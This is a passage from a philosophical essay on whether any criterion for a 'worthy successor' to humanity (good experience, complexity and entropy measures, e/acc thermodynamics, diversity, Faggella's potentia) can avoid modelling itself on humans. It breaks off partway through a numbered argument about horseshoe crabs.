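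It is strange to judge a hope's accuracy by its likeness to what is hoped for, since a thought about a triangle can be accurate without having three sides. Sinhababu replies that feelings are less like thoughts than like pictures, or like empathy, which is accurate when the empathiser feels what the other person feels. He also thinks that nothing else in the natural world could make the hopes of all possible creatures accurate about the same thing. That may be true, but it is a reason to accept his account only for someone already confident that there is one thing all of them should hope for. The argument was supposed to persuade constructivists, who don't have that confidence.

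### From a feeling to a fact about value

The first step of the argument also has a problem, which Joe Carlsmith raises in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022). His opponents treat the goodness of pleasure like the redness of a red experience. A person can be wrong about whether a tomato is red, since the light may be deceptive, but she can hardly be wrong that it looks red to her. Likewise, there is supposed to be no difference between pleasure seeming good and being good.

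Carlsmith argues that if value is something over and above a feeling, and can't be reduced to anything in the natural world, then being directly acquainted with the feeling doesn't help us learn about its value. A person may be as directly aware of pleasure as she can be of anything, but its value would be a further fact, and she would still need some way of finding out about it.

Sinhababu avoids this objection by holding that goodness is an ordinary part of nature, identical to pleasure just as water is identical to H₂O. But introspection may show someone what her pleasure is like without showing her that this quality is what people have been arguing about when they argue about the good. Chemists could identify water with H₂O because the identification explained why water boils and freezes as it does. Goodness is supposed to make things worth wanting, and a person can know what pleasure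 is like and still wonder whether a galaxy full of it would be worth building.

In the premise that people find their pleasures good, "good" can mean two things. It can describe a quality, as when a hot bath feels good, or express a verdict, as when someone says that a bath was a good idea. Introspection has an excellent record with qualities such as loudness, so it is fair to trust it about what feels good. That record is not a reason to trust it about verdicts, because observing how an experience feels doesn't show whether it ought to be valued.

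So the argument probably doesn't prove moral realism to anyone who doubts it, but a weaker claim is enough for the question of anthropocentrism. Even if nothing is valuable apart from valuers, creatures in pain generally want it to stop, and they don't get that wish from people. If octopuses can feel, an octopus philosopher who had never met a human might choose good experience as her criterion. Her reasons would be the same as Rees's, so it would be odd to say that only his were modelled on humans.

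### How anyone would tell

Choosing a successor by this criterion requires knowing which minds are conscious, and reliance on the human case is much harder to avoid here. *Anthropocentrism* (Ye, 2025), an essay on how to study consciousness in animals and machines, compares the human standpoint to glasses fused to the wearer's face. People have direct access only to human consciousness, so they build their methods around it. They then tend to treat it as the standard for consciousness in general, which affects what they look for.

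Ye thinks nobody can escape the human perspective, but that there are better and worse ways of using it. In *benign* anthropocentrism, researchers start from human experience and stay open to other forms. In *pernicious* anthropocentrism, they make some human trait a requirement without independent reasons, and discount evidence that doesn't fit. Ye's example is the mirror test, in which an animal shows self-awareness by recognising its reflection. Great apes, elephants and dolphins can pass it, but many clever animals fail. It would be pernicious to conclude that the animals that fail have no self-awareness at all. In 2017 the researcher Alexandra Horowitz gave dogs an "olfactory mirror" instead, and they could tell their own modified scent from the scents of others.

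Fish are a similar case. For decades scientists dismissed the idea that fish feel pain because fish lack a neocortex, the part of the brain they associated with pain in humans. Later work found that fish have specialised receptors for harmful stimuli, show stress when injured and learn to avoid what hurt them. Ye rightly presents this as a correction of human bias, but the new standard, though broader, was still based on humans. Scientists presumably took stress and avoidance as signs of pain because people in pain show them.

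Researchers who want to know whether a test for consciousness works eventually have to try it on people, who can report what they feel. This doesn't by itself make consciousness a human property, just as temperature wouldn't be a human property if every thermometer had been designed for human mouths. But physicists can check one kind of thermometer against another, and they have theories of heat that don't depend on thermometers. Consciousness researchers have nothing comparable, so it is harder for them to show that the reliance on people affects only the tests.

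With machines, the bias can go either way. Ye mentions people who rule out machine consciousness because computers aren't biological, and others who attribute consciousness to chatbots because they talk well. Both tendencies appeared in May 2026, when Pope Leo presented an encyclical on AI with Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah beside him. According to *The Pope Says Machines Can’t Feel*, the encyclical says that AI systems have no experiences or bodies and feel neither joy nor pain. Olah said his researchers find internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease". The two men disagreed, but both compared machines with humans. The pope mentioned the body, which computers lack, and Olah listed human emotions. If a machine had feelings unlike any human ones, neither approach would be likely to find them.

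Rees suggested a test in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). Once robots can observe and interpret their surroundings as well as we do, he wrote, we'll be able to relate to them, at least in some respects, as we do to other people, and we'll have no more reason to call them zombies than to call our neighbours zombies. But a zombie is by definition something a person could relate to in just this way. We also think our neighbours feel what we feel in large part because they have human brains, which robots would not have.

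Ye recommends that researchers stop asking whether a system is conscious and ask how its consciousness compares with that of other systems. This is sensible for research on bees and crabs, but it doesn't help Rees, whose advice to step aside depends on whether machines are conscious at all. Comparing a machine's consciousness with a human's assumes that the machine has some. A mistake in either direction would be terrible by Rees's standards, since people might surrender the future to machines that aren't conscious or keep control over conscious machines that deserved better.

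In practice, tests for consciousness can therefore reintroduce human resemblance as a criterion. A committee might want only that a successor have good experiences, but if its members can recognise experience only in things rather like themselves, they will choose a successor that resembles them.

### A nervous system that has to be grown

Some writers make resemblance to humans part of the criterion itself. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that AI could never have a rightful claim to lead the universe, even if it became conscious. He argues that a leader needs a sound ethics, which requires understanding what one's actions do to others, and that this understanding requires emotions felt through a central nervous system. He also holds that such a system has to be grown and can't be manufactured or simulated. Stewart thinks an AI without one might imitate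 empathy but would be as untrustworthy as a human psychopath, and might abandon its ethics as soon as its calculations changed.

Stewart's argument is partly plausible. Someone who has never been in pain may well understand cruelty less deeply than someone who has, and an ethics with no feeling behind it might be easier to drop. This supports requiring that a successor be able to suffer and care, but Stewart needs another argument to show that only grown nerves make this possible. His evidence is mostly a description of what emotions are like in people, such as a faster heartbeat and expanding lungs in fear, and sweaty palms in love. If people had evolved without lungs, the list would have been different, so this part of his criterion is modeled on humans.

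The requirement also fits Stewart's conclusion badly. Central nervous systems are, by his account, more than 500 million years old, and mice have them. If having one doesn't qualify a mouse to lead the universe, a nervous system is at most one requirement among several. Stewart does credit language and civilisation with making humans special. His argument would also give no clear reason to reject an artificial brain that engineers one day grew from living cells and gave a body, since he writes that the best foundation for leadership will always be DNA, which isn't unique to humans.

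Stewart and Sinhababu both start from the fact that pain feels bad but reach very different conclusions. Sinhababu thinks the feeling matters wherever it occurs, and suspects that evolution makes most moral beliefs unreliable. Stewart takes nearly the opposite view of evolution, trusting it to have "surfaced fundamental truths" through human bodies.

### Adding to consciousness

Few people would accept good experience as the only criterion for a worthy successor, partly because that criterion could favor sheer numbers. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* describes how, on ethical and scientific assumptions that are not unreasonable, their combined interests would vastly outweigh those of humanity. If only the total amount of good experience counts, the best successor might be an enormous population of contented insects.

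Engineers could do better than beetles by filling the galaxy with tiny identical circuits, each feeling the same simple pleasure for ever. This would be a trivial maximum, a state that scores highest on a measure of value but contains nothing that even the measure's defenders would call worthy. Sinhababu could perhaps accept it. Faggella, who speaks of forms of moral value that people could never imagine, presumably wouldn't. But to explain why, he needs to rank experiences by something other than how good they feel, and the obvious rankings favour the kinds of experience that people have or hope to have.

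Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) makes these additions openly. Scott Alexander imagines a future in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics and philosophy, and build monuments to the great robots of the past. He contrasts this future, which he would find basically fine, with one in which an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips. He says that losing consciousness forever might be a total loss, but he also wants successors who are distinct individuals and hopes they'll have art, science, philosophy and curiosity.

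Alexander recognizes that much of this depends on being human. Any goal, even making paperclips, gives a machine some reason to study physics, but the arts may have narrower origins. He suggests that music is largely a by-product of how the human brain happens to work, and that other arts may come from a drive to show off that makes sense only among separate individuals. A mind without that history might have no art and not miss it. Creatures that lived as a single colony would probably not have put individuality on the list, and might have found a society of separate people lonely and wasteful.

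Alexander adds a case that none of these properties settles. A fleet of aliens, conscious, individual and more advanced than we are, comes to kill everyone and take the earth. He expects that even Larry Page would fight them. He reasons that rights to life, liberty and property come first, and that aliens who would violate them aren't as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force. This condition on how the successor arrives protects humans, but it needn't exist only for their sake, since robots could object to an invasion on the same grounds.

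All this makes Alexander's list both more attractive and more anthropocentric than consciousness alone. He is open about this, and wants "a successor species we can be proud of". But someone who defends consciousness as a cosmic value has a problem if they respond to the beetle example by adding art and individuality without explaining where those criteria came from.

### Agency without feeling

Some critics think the criterion is too narrow even without such additions, because it leaves out minds that pursue goals but feel nothing. A post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre considers a computer that is aware of itself but has no experiences. Putting it in a situation it doesn't like "seems bad as well", and the reason can't be how the situation feels to the computer. This intuition is weaker than the one about pain, and it may rest on the word "like", which normally implies feeling. But it isn't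 absurd, since breaking a promise to the dead also frustrates a wish they had, though they experience nothing.

Pumo, in *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, builds a speculative ethics on this idea. Pumo calls intelligent beings without experience "blindminds" and proposes that agency, not sentience, makes a being matter. On this view, an agent benefits from having more agency, meaning more options it can actually take up. Feeling is one of those options, so a being could choose to be a blindmind for a while, as long as it could later choose to regain experience. A world organised to keep possibilities open wouldn't have to give up consciousness just because unconscious minds were more efficient.

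The immediate worry is another trivial maximum, a galaxy full of small programs whose wishes are granted instantly. Pumo replies that a system's agency isn't the sum of what its parts can do separately. If a human's cells were separated and each kept alive in comfort, no number of them would have the options open to one human, because what cells can do depends on their connections. Agency therefore has to be measured across the whole system. For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser doesn't qualify, however clever it is and however much it wants paperclips. Pumo rates it as worse than a rock because its goal closes off nearly everybody else's choices.

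A criterion based on agency includes minds that one based on consciousness excludes, so it is less parochial in that respect. But it isn't obviously less human. Keeping options open is a familiar ideal among people who live in free societies, and many humans have preferred a settled vocation or obedience to a god. Pumo tries to accommodate them by letting a person spend trillions of years as a medieval peasant, provided that someone regularly wakes him up to ask whether he wants to go on. The peasant might reasonably object that a life with these interruptions isn't the one he chose. Pumo also explains why others may stop the paperclip maximiser, but gives it no reason that it could accept.

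### A civilisation that feels nothing

Suppose that a civilisation of blindminds, beings that have never felt anything, has spread across a dozen stars. They build bridges, settle disputes and plan a million years ahead. A human envoy asks what would make a successor worthy of replacing them, and they answer that it must never lose a record. They have struggled against the decay of information throughout their history, they are very good at preserving it, and they regard a civilisation that forgets its dead as barely a civilisation.

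The envoy and her hosts each suspect the other of choosing the trait they are proud of as the criterion for a successor. She says that a successor should be conscious. In a way, her hosts know what she means, since they have a complete map of her nervous system and can predict to the millisecond when she'll say "ouch". They can see that she avoids pain, but they avoid things too, and nothing on the map shows that her kind of avoidance matters more than theirs.

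A defender of the introspection argument will say that the blindminds are missing evidence, like people born deaf in a discussion of volume. But a deaf engineer can use a sound meter to confirm that a trumpet is louder than a flute, while no instrument can show the blindminds that pain is bad. Sinhababu also has no standard of accurate feeling by which to correct them, because he defines the good as what should please all beings who can be pleased or displeased, and the blindminds can't be either.

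The envoy has plans as well as feelings, so she knows both failure and suffering, while the blindminds know only failure. This supports her claim that suffering matters in a way that mere failure doesn't. But she makes the comparison as a creature that feels, and she knows failure mostly as something that hurts. If there are facts about value of the kind Rawlette describes, she is right and the blindminds can't find out. Otherwise, she has a reason that any feeling creature could share but the blindminds never will.

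A criterion of good experience is centred on beings that feel, which may include fish, octopuses and extraterrestrial life, so "anthropocentric" is the wrong word for it. Someone could still call the criterion biased, but the bias isn't towards humanity, and the beings it leaves out can't suffer from the exclusion.

A conscious successor could become like the blindminds. In work published in 2018, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that consciousness helps creatures cope with surprises in their environment. A civilisation that had mastered its surroundings would meet few surprises, so its consciousness might fade, like the eyes of cave fish, or pass from its members into their technology. This is speculation, since nobody has observed a mature civilisation, and it depends on a particular view of what consciousness is for. If it is true, Rees's advice would hold only for a time, because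 people might step aside for conscious machines and still leave the universe to zombies, even if nobody had deceived them.

Introspection would give the successor some protection against losing consciousness. As long as its members can feel, they have their own reason to want good experiences to continue, and they might refuse a redesign that would end those experiences. But if consciousness fades slowly, each generation has a little less feeling to weigh against the advantages of running faster. They would have to protect consciousness early, while they could still tell what they would lose.

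## Complexity and entropy as criteria

A physical or mathematical quantity looks like the cleanest escape from anthropocentrism. A civilisation that feels nothing could never confirm that pain is bad, but it could measure the entropy of a gas and get the same answer as a human. If a successor's worth lay in its complexity, and complexity could be defined without mentioning people, then octopuses and machines could apply the standard as well as we could, and nobody would have to guess what the successor felt.

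Rudolf Laine often hears people in technology say that complexity is obviously what has value. They argue that brains, societies and nearly everything else people care about are very complicated, so a broad-minded person should value complexity wherever it occurs. The inference is weak, because nearly everyone people care about also contains carbon, and nobody concludes that carbon is what matters. But complexity has exact definitions, so it is possible to work out what the criterion would recommend.

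### Three strings and a box of gas

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The *Shannon entropy* of a source of symbols measures how uncertain the next symbol is. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each symbol and the sum runs over all the symbols. H is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

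Suppose we have three strings, each 1,000 characters long, made from 26 letters and a space. The first repeats the letter *a*, the second is a passage of English prose, and the third comes from rolling a fair 27-sided die.

For the repeated letter, *a* has probability 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0. For the die, every symbol has probability 1/27, so the entropy is log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per character, the maximum for 27 symbols. English falls in between. Some letters are more common than others, which lowers the entropy to about 4 bits, and readers can often guess the next letter from the words before it, which lowers it much further.

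| String | Entropy per character | Shortest program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated letter | 0 bits | One line: print *a* 1,000 times |
| English prose | Perhaps 1 to 2 bits, allowing for context | Shorter than the text, but still long |
| Random letters | About 4.75 bits | Almost certainly about as long as the text, some 4,750 bits |

The random letters have no short program because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. At most about one such string in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself. By both measures, a page of die rolls is more complex than a page of *Middlemarch*.

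Entropy in physics works in much the same way. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) explain in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* that Boltzmann entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that share the same large-scale appearance. Suppose a box holds 100 particles and an observer can see only how many are in each half. If all are on the left, only one arrangement fits, and the entropy is 0. If 90 are on the left and 10 on the right, about 1.7 × 10¹³ arrangements fit, and the entropy is 44 bits. An even split allows about 10²⁹ arrangements, or 96 bits, more than any other split. A gas left to itself spreads out because far more arrangements are spread out than concentrated.

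### What scores highest

Laine objects that each of these quantities has a trivial maximum. Kolmogorov complexity is highest when everything is structureless noise, and entropy is highest when the universe is a thin cloud of gas. Some people turn to *negentropy* instead, the amount by which a system falls short of its maximum entropy, but Laine replies that this is highest when everything is motionless at absolute zero. No successionist wants any of these futures. Laine suspects that "intelligence" seems safer only because nobody can define it mathematically, and that a definition would reveal an equally silly maximum. He regards Faggella's "potentia" as a new word invented to avoid the same problem.

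His suspicion about intelligence is a guess, but the point about entropy refutes the view that more of it is always better. A defender could reply that complexity is good only up to a point. That is reasonable, but then someone has to say how much is enough. Physics doesn't determine the amount, and a person who chose it by imagining various futures and picking her favorite would be relying on her own taste.

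### Measures that peak between order and noise

Scientists who study complexity had run into this problem decades earlier. According to *Defining Complexity*, the computer scientist Charles Bennett considers entropy and free energy (the energy available to do work) unsuitable as measures of complexity. He prefers *logical depth*, which is roughly how long the shortest program for a string takes to run. More exactly, it is the running time of the fastest program that outputs the string and is at most a few bits longer than the shortest one that does. The definition allows the extra bits because the shortest program might be far slower than a slightly longer one.

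The program for the repeated letter finishes almost at once. So does the program for the random letters, which only copies out a list, so both strings are shallow. A deep string has a short program that takes a very long time to run. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, give the example of a protein. A long program could list where everything in the molecule is. A much shorter one could work out the structure from quantum chemistry, but it would take a very long time. Bennett treats the shorter program as the more plausible account of how a thing came about, so deep objects are those with a long history. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives life as presumably the prime example.

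The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a different repair. In *Effective Complexity* (2004), they define the effective complexity of a thing as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities, which leaves out random and incidental features. Gell-Mann illustrates this with neckties in *Simplicity and Complexity* (2001). A tie with stripes in three colours, repeated at the same spacing, has a pattern that takes a few words to describe, while a hand-painted tie from Austin, Texas, needs a very long description. Neither description includes soup stains, because they are incidental.

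Gell-Mann separates pattern from accident by treating a thing as one member of a set whose members share its regularities and differ in everything else. Only the description of the set counts toward the thing's effective complexity. For a random string of 1,000 characters, the set is every string of that length, which is very easy to describe. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, proved that incompressible strings have low effective complexity and that some other strings have an effective complexity close to their full length.

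Something can have a great deal of logical depth but very little effective complexity. Gell-Mann concludes that this is true of the energy levels of atomic nuclei, which follow from a few simple laws but require calculations so elaborate that computers in 2001 couldn't handle them properly. A successionist who wanted "complexity" would have to choose between the two. Wiesner and Ladyman think no single number could ever measure complexity, which they treat as a collection of features, such as feedback, memory and robustness. They hold that any measure captures only some of these features.

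### Coffee and cream

Aaronson and colleagues tested a measure of this kind on a simulated cup of coffee. The cup is easy to describe at first, when the cream sits in a layer on top of the coffee, and again once the two have fully mixed. In between, the cream forms tendrils and swirls that take much longer to describe. The researchers wanted a number that would rise and fall with the length of that description.

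Their cup is a square grid, with cream filling the top half and coffee the bottom half. At each step of the main version, the program randomly picks a neighbouring pair of unlike particles and swaps them. To estimate entropy, the researchers compressed an image of the grid with gzip, a file-compression program, and recorded the file size. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the image by replacing each cell with the average of the cells around it, then sorted the results into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed. Blurring removes random speckle and leaves large shapes, so they called the compressed size of the blurred image the *apparent complexity*.

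Entropy rose over the run, while apparent complexity rose to a peak and then fell. The peak was higher in larger cups, roughly in proportion to the width of the grid, and the time to reach it grew with the number of particles.

In a second version of the model, the cream particles moved independently and could share a cell. Apparent complexity rose and fell there too, even though the researchers could prove that this version never becomes complex. The false peak came from sorting cells into categories. Where a smooth gradient crossed the boundary between two categories, small fluctuations moved cells back and forth between them, which looked like structure. When the researchers used seven categories and corrected for cells on the border, most of the false peak disappeared, but the peak in the swapping version remained. This is good evidence that the swapping version's peak is real, although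 Aaronson and colleagues had no proof of it, and compression gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description.

Blurring also requires someone to decide what counts as speckle, a problem Aaronson and colleagues raise themselves. If they blur out whatever the human eye barely notices, they may learn more about human eyes than about coffee. They considered *sophistication*, a measure that goes back to Kolmogorov and needs no such decision. It is based on the best two-part description of a string, in which one part gives the pattern and the other gives the random details. Sophistication is the length of the part that gives the pattern.

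But the sophistication of a coffee cup never becomes large. The cup starts in a simple state and follows a simple, partly random rule, so "a typical result of running this rule for so many steps" is a short and complete account of its pattern. The tendrils count as random detail. Gell-Mann believes that the history of the universe also comes from simple laws and a long string of accidents. If he is right, the same reasoning seems to make brains and rainforests random detail too. The measure that relies least on an observer would then be useless to a successionist, because it would give almost the same value to a galaxy full of minds as to a galaxy full of dust.

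### Choosing a measure by its results

The repaired measures all give low scores to both the repeated letter and the random letters, as their inventors intended. Gell-Mann and Lloyd recommend effective complexity partly because it comes closest to what people mean by "complexity" in ordinary conversation. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) labels it "Good" that simple objects and random objects have low logical depth, and "Bad" that some highly organised ones do too. Aaronson and colleagues say that apparent complexity gave results that best matched human intuition, but they count its dependence on that intuition as a disadvantage.

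This looks like the revision that the fourth question asks about. When a measure ranked noise as the most complex, researchers looked for another measure instead of accepting that result. A critic can say that the researchers' own judgments of what is complex were the standard all along.

The reply is that every science starts this way. Chemists first identified acids by their sour taste, then found other properties that sour substances shared. Taste helped them identify what they were trying to define, but the modern definition of an acid does not depend on it and covers many substances that nobody has tasted. Complexity may be similar. Aaronson and colleagues cite a theorem by Luis Antunes and Lance Fortnow, who showed that a version of sophistication and a version of logical depth give nearly the same value for every string, even though one is based on the size of a pattern and the other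 on running time. When two definitions built on different ideas agree so closely, they probably capture something more than a human preference.

Patterns are also useful to creatures other than us. In *Chapter 19 "Plectics"* (1996), Gell-Mann describes how anything that learns or evolves compresses the regularities it meets into a model, which it uses to predict what will happen. An octopus has to do this as much as a physicist does, so the difference between pattern and noise probably matters to it too.

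An observer's choices still matter when someone applies the measure, and one such choice is which computer to use. A string can have a very short program on a machine that has that string built in. The choice has a limited effect on Kolmogorov complexity, because translating from one programming language to another adds a fixed length to the program, however long the string is. For a description of a whole civilisation, the difference would be negligible. Logical depth is more sensitive to the choice, since a different machine can change it drastically if the definition counts only programs slightly longer than the shortest one.

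Choosing the level of detail is a bigger problem. Gell-Mann remarks that a dry cleaner may treat the pattern of a tie as incidental and the stains as the regularity that matters. Aaronson and colleagues answer that physics limits the choice. Particles in the cup affect only their neighbours, so it makes sense to average over neighbouring cells. This doesn't determine how large an area to average over, which the researchers chose by experiment. A glass of pond water looks uniform from across a room but is full of activity under a microscope. Two observers as different in size as a microbe and a whale might both average sensibly and still disagree about which of two ponds was more complex.

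*Objectivity, Information, and Maxwell's Demon* (2022) proposes a "contextual" kind of objectivity for such measures. On the natural reading, how complex a thing is becomes a matter of fact once the level of detail is fixed, just as whether a house is to the left of a church is a matter of fact once the viewer's position is fixed. That seems right, and it means that complexity depends on an observer, but not necessarily a human one. Gell-Mann says that it depends on "who or what" is doing the describing. A committee choosing a successor could still pick a scale at which humans look impressive, but it could also repeat the measurement at many scales and publish all the results.

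Complexity, at least as a scientific concept, can probably be defined without using humans as the model. It also doesn't depend on human benefit, since nobody gains from the logical depth of a distant galaxy. But the concept gives no reason to value complexity, just as the chemical definition of acid explains why lemons and vinegar behave alike but not whether acids are good. A criterion for a worthy successor requires a judgment about what is good, and agreement among the definitions of complexity doesn't support one.

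The repaired measures can also be maximized by trivial things. Gell-Mann's examples of complex things include the plot of a novel, Japanese culture and the United States tax code. A tax code the size of a galaxy, with no taxpayers, would have enormous effective complexity. A galaxy filled with the output of a pointless calculation that took a trillion years could have great logical depth. People who value complexity usually mean the kind found in forests, cities and minds, and they would have to explain how it differs from the tax code's complexity without just listing the things they like.

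Being complex would also give the successor very little reason to remain complex. A creature in pain has a reason to want the pain to stop, but no creature experiences its own effective complexity in a comparable way. If a machine found a simpler design that did everything it wanted, it would presumably adopt that design and consider it an improvement, as engineers usually do.

### The "will of the universe"

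Some people look to physics for the missing reason. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos, and a co-author known as bayeslord say the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean a thermodynamic bias towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture more and more free energy. They have no particular loyalty to biological life. They call it "awfully anthropocentric" to insist that the future belong to enhanced humans, and expect people to come to see that view as we now see the belief that the sun goes round the earth.

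The physics comes from Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, which builds on a 1999 result comparing the likelihood of a process with that of its reverse. A film of billiard balls slowing down on a table looks absurd in reverse, because the warmed cloth would have to give its heat back to the balls at just the right moments. The reverse of a process becomes exponentially less likely as the process releases more entropy into its surroundings. England used this to compare two possible outcomes of the same process. Other things being equal, matter driven by an outside energy source is more likely to end up in a state that it reached by absorbing and dissipating a lot of that energy. Verdon and bayeslord take this to explain life, evolution, intelligence and eventually capitalism.

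Most of the difficulty lies in the phrase "other things being equal". *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on England's equations, points out that they contain several terms besides dissipation. In the discussion below the essay, a mathematics student argues that these terms can easily outweigh dissipation and are nearly impossible to estimate for anything complicated. The student also quotes England's 2015 warning that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

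England's result also assumes a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and receives energy from outside. The sunlit earth is such a system, but the universe as a whole isn't, since as far as anyone knows there is nothing outside it. And if the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour black holes. In the essay's example, a civilisation uses all the energy of the Milky Way and diverts one black hole to stop it merging with another. By the essay's estimate, this one precaution would prevent more entropy than the civilisation could otherwise produce in three trillion years.

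England's idea may hold on a smaller scale. Most regions inside the universe exchange energy with their surroundings, and in some of them, perhaps including the early earth, the balance may well tip towards organised structures. That would be an interesting discovery about the origin of life, but it wouldn't show that the universe is heading towards greater civilisations. Aaronson and colleagues describe the expected course of the universe as much like that of the coffee cup, with a smooth beginning, stars and planets in the middle, and a cold, uniform end in about 10¹⁰⁰ years. The second law of thermodynamics says that the entropy of a closed system increases, so anyone who infers a goal for the universe from it should conclude that the goal is this uniform end state.

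Even if the physics were right and matter everywhere tended to form ever larger and cleverer civilisations, it wouldn't follow that anybody ought to help. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how, and philosophers still call this the is-ought gap. To cross it, Verdon needs a further premise, such as that whatever the universe tends towards is good. A reader of the *Notes* answered with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about the nutrients, most people would not accept this as a reason to withhold treatment.

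The premise also has a problem if the tendency is as strong as Verdon suggests. If greater civilisations are bound to come, no movement is needed to bring them about, and if people can prevent them, the universe's tendency to produce them can't settle whether people should.

Perhaps Verdon's view doesn't depend on the physics, and he simply believes that large, intelligent civilisations are good. He may have excellent reasons. But the *Notes* describe converting free energy into "utility", and no instrument measures utility in that sense, so somebody has to decide what is useful and for whom. Attributing a will to the universe also models it on a person, which is inconsistent with criticising rival philosophies as anthropocentric. Gell-Mann was already warning against this use of science in 1996. He thought people had done great harm by taking scientific metaphors too seriously in human affairs,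 and gave social Darwinism as an example.

### Diversity

Diversity is related to complexity but more appealing, and it can also be measured, for example with Shannon's formula. Wiesner and Ladyman describe how ecologists treat the share of each species in a habitat as a probability, calculate the entropy H, and raise 2 to the power of H. If a reef has four equally common species, H is 2 bits and the result is 4. If one species makes up 97% of the animals and the other three 1% each, H is about 0.24 bits and the result is about 1.2, so by this measure the reef is hardly more diverse than one with a single species.

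Thomas Aquinas observed that an angel may be better than a stone, but two angels are not necessarily better than an angel and a stone. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, start from this observation and ask whether diversity is good in itself. They imagine that the universe is about to be destroyed and humanity can save one small capsule, which can hold either three cups or a cup, a ball and a shoe. Although no one will ever see the objects, Baum and Owe would save the more diverse set.

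They realise that they may care about these objects only as relics of human civilisation, much as collectors care about Napoleon's hat because it was Napoleon's. So they replace the objects with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, which are known only to differ from one another. They would still rather have one of each than three of a kind, even if a random process rather than a human made the selection. They confidently conclude that diversity has intrinsic value in at least some cases.

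The made-up names remove the connection with human history, but they also allow another explanation for the preference for variety. If I don't know what a blargh is, choosing three blarghs is a gamble, because blarghs might be worthless. Choosing one of each is safer. People might therefore prefer variety because it spreads risk, and that preference would disappear if they knew that all three things were equally good. Baum and Owe could repeat the experiment with that information added. I suspect many people would still choose variety, though less firmly.

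Baum and Owe are less certain about other cases. If the capsule had to hold three people in excruciating pain, they tentatively think it would be better for all three to have the same kind of pain, which suggests that variety improves only things that are not already bad. They also consider whether there can be too much diversity. The philosopher Katie McShane describes a natural world with so many different kinds of thing that it has hardly any unity. Baum and Owe answer that too many species are bad for how an ecosystem functions, but that this practical objection doesn't show that diversity itself is bad. They find that many types of diversity are valuable in large amounts as well as small.

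But high diversity can look like noise. In a library of random books, no two are alike, so by a simple count of types it is as diverse as a library can be. Baum and Owe propose that the definition of diversity cover a group's patterns and structures as well as its individual members. This is a sensible change, similar to the one Gell-Mann and Lloyd made to the definition of complexity. It also raises the dry cleaner's problem again, since somebody has to decide which differences make two things different in kind.

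This case for diversity is not anthropocentric, because the reasoning about the capsule does not refer to any benefit to people, and a civilisation of octopuses could go through it with their own household objects. It also does not require a controversial view about what value is. Morrow (2024), in *Toward a consensus on the intrinsic value of biodiversity*, separates a weak sense of intrinsic value from two stronger ones, one involving moral standing and the other complete independence from valuers. She doubts that biodiversity has value in either of the stronger senses, but the weak sense is neutral on both points, so a constructivist could accept it as readily as a realist.

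Diversity is a difficult criterion for successionists because, to the extent that it matters, it is a reason to keep humans. A world with people and artificial minds contains more kinds of mind than one with artificial minds alone. The machines could make up the difference by inventing many new kinds of mind after people had gone, but they could also do that with people still there. Baum and Owe also think diversity may be a weak value compared with others, so it probably couldn't justify anything as drastic as giving up the future.

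## Potentia, higher goods and survival as criteria

Daniel Faggella bases his criterion for a worthy successor on *potentia*, his term for every power that helps a living thing persist, including claws, photosynthesis, memory and language. Almost any creature with a power such as sight has a reason to keep it, whereas a machine that finds a simpler design has no reason to keep its old complexity. In his view, a worthy successor would develop these powers far beyond the human level.

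Faggella thinks this frees the criterion from human goods. Shells protected sea creatures long before humans existed. He regards love and humour as powers that life acquired later, and he sees no reason why the list of such powers should end with the ones people enjoy. He calls the hope of keeping human-like creatures in charge forever an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

### What Spinoza meant by it

The term *potentia* comes from Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, who used two Latin words for power. According to *Power*, a reference entry on his thought, *potentia* typically means causal efficacy or the power of acting, which a flooding river has, while *potestas* has more to do with politics.

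In his *Ethics*, Spinoza holds that every finite thing strives to stay in existence. Philosophers call this striving *conatus*, and *Spinoza's Metaphysics of Desire* explains that he identifies it with the thing's causal powers. This identification is presumably why Faggella defines potentia by its contribution to survival.

But Faggella cares mostly about growth, and survival doesn't require it. A barnacle on a good rock can persist without acquiring any new powers. Spinoza also claimed that things strive to increase their power, and Della Rocca, in *Perseverance, Power, and Eternity*, says this has puzzled commentators as much as his claim that they strive to persist. Della Rocca's solution relies on Spinoza's idea that a thing's essence is purely positive, with no negation in it. Anyone who doesn't share that metaphysics needs another reason to move from survival to growth.

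Spinoza's view of value also fits poorly with using potentia as a criterion. He thought that people judge things good because they strive for them, rather than the other way round. He wrote that music is good for a melancholy person, bad for a mourner and neither for a deaf person. On this account, a crab's powers are good for the crab and a machine's powers are good for the machine. Humans have a reason to look after human powers, but it is hard to see why they would have a reason to hand the future to something with greater powers. If everything strives to persist, one would expect people to resist being replaced.

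### The ladder

To show that greater powers bring greater goods, Faggella compares people with horseshoe crabs. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans reach goods, such as friendship and music, that a horseshoe crab can't have or even imagine.
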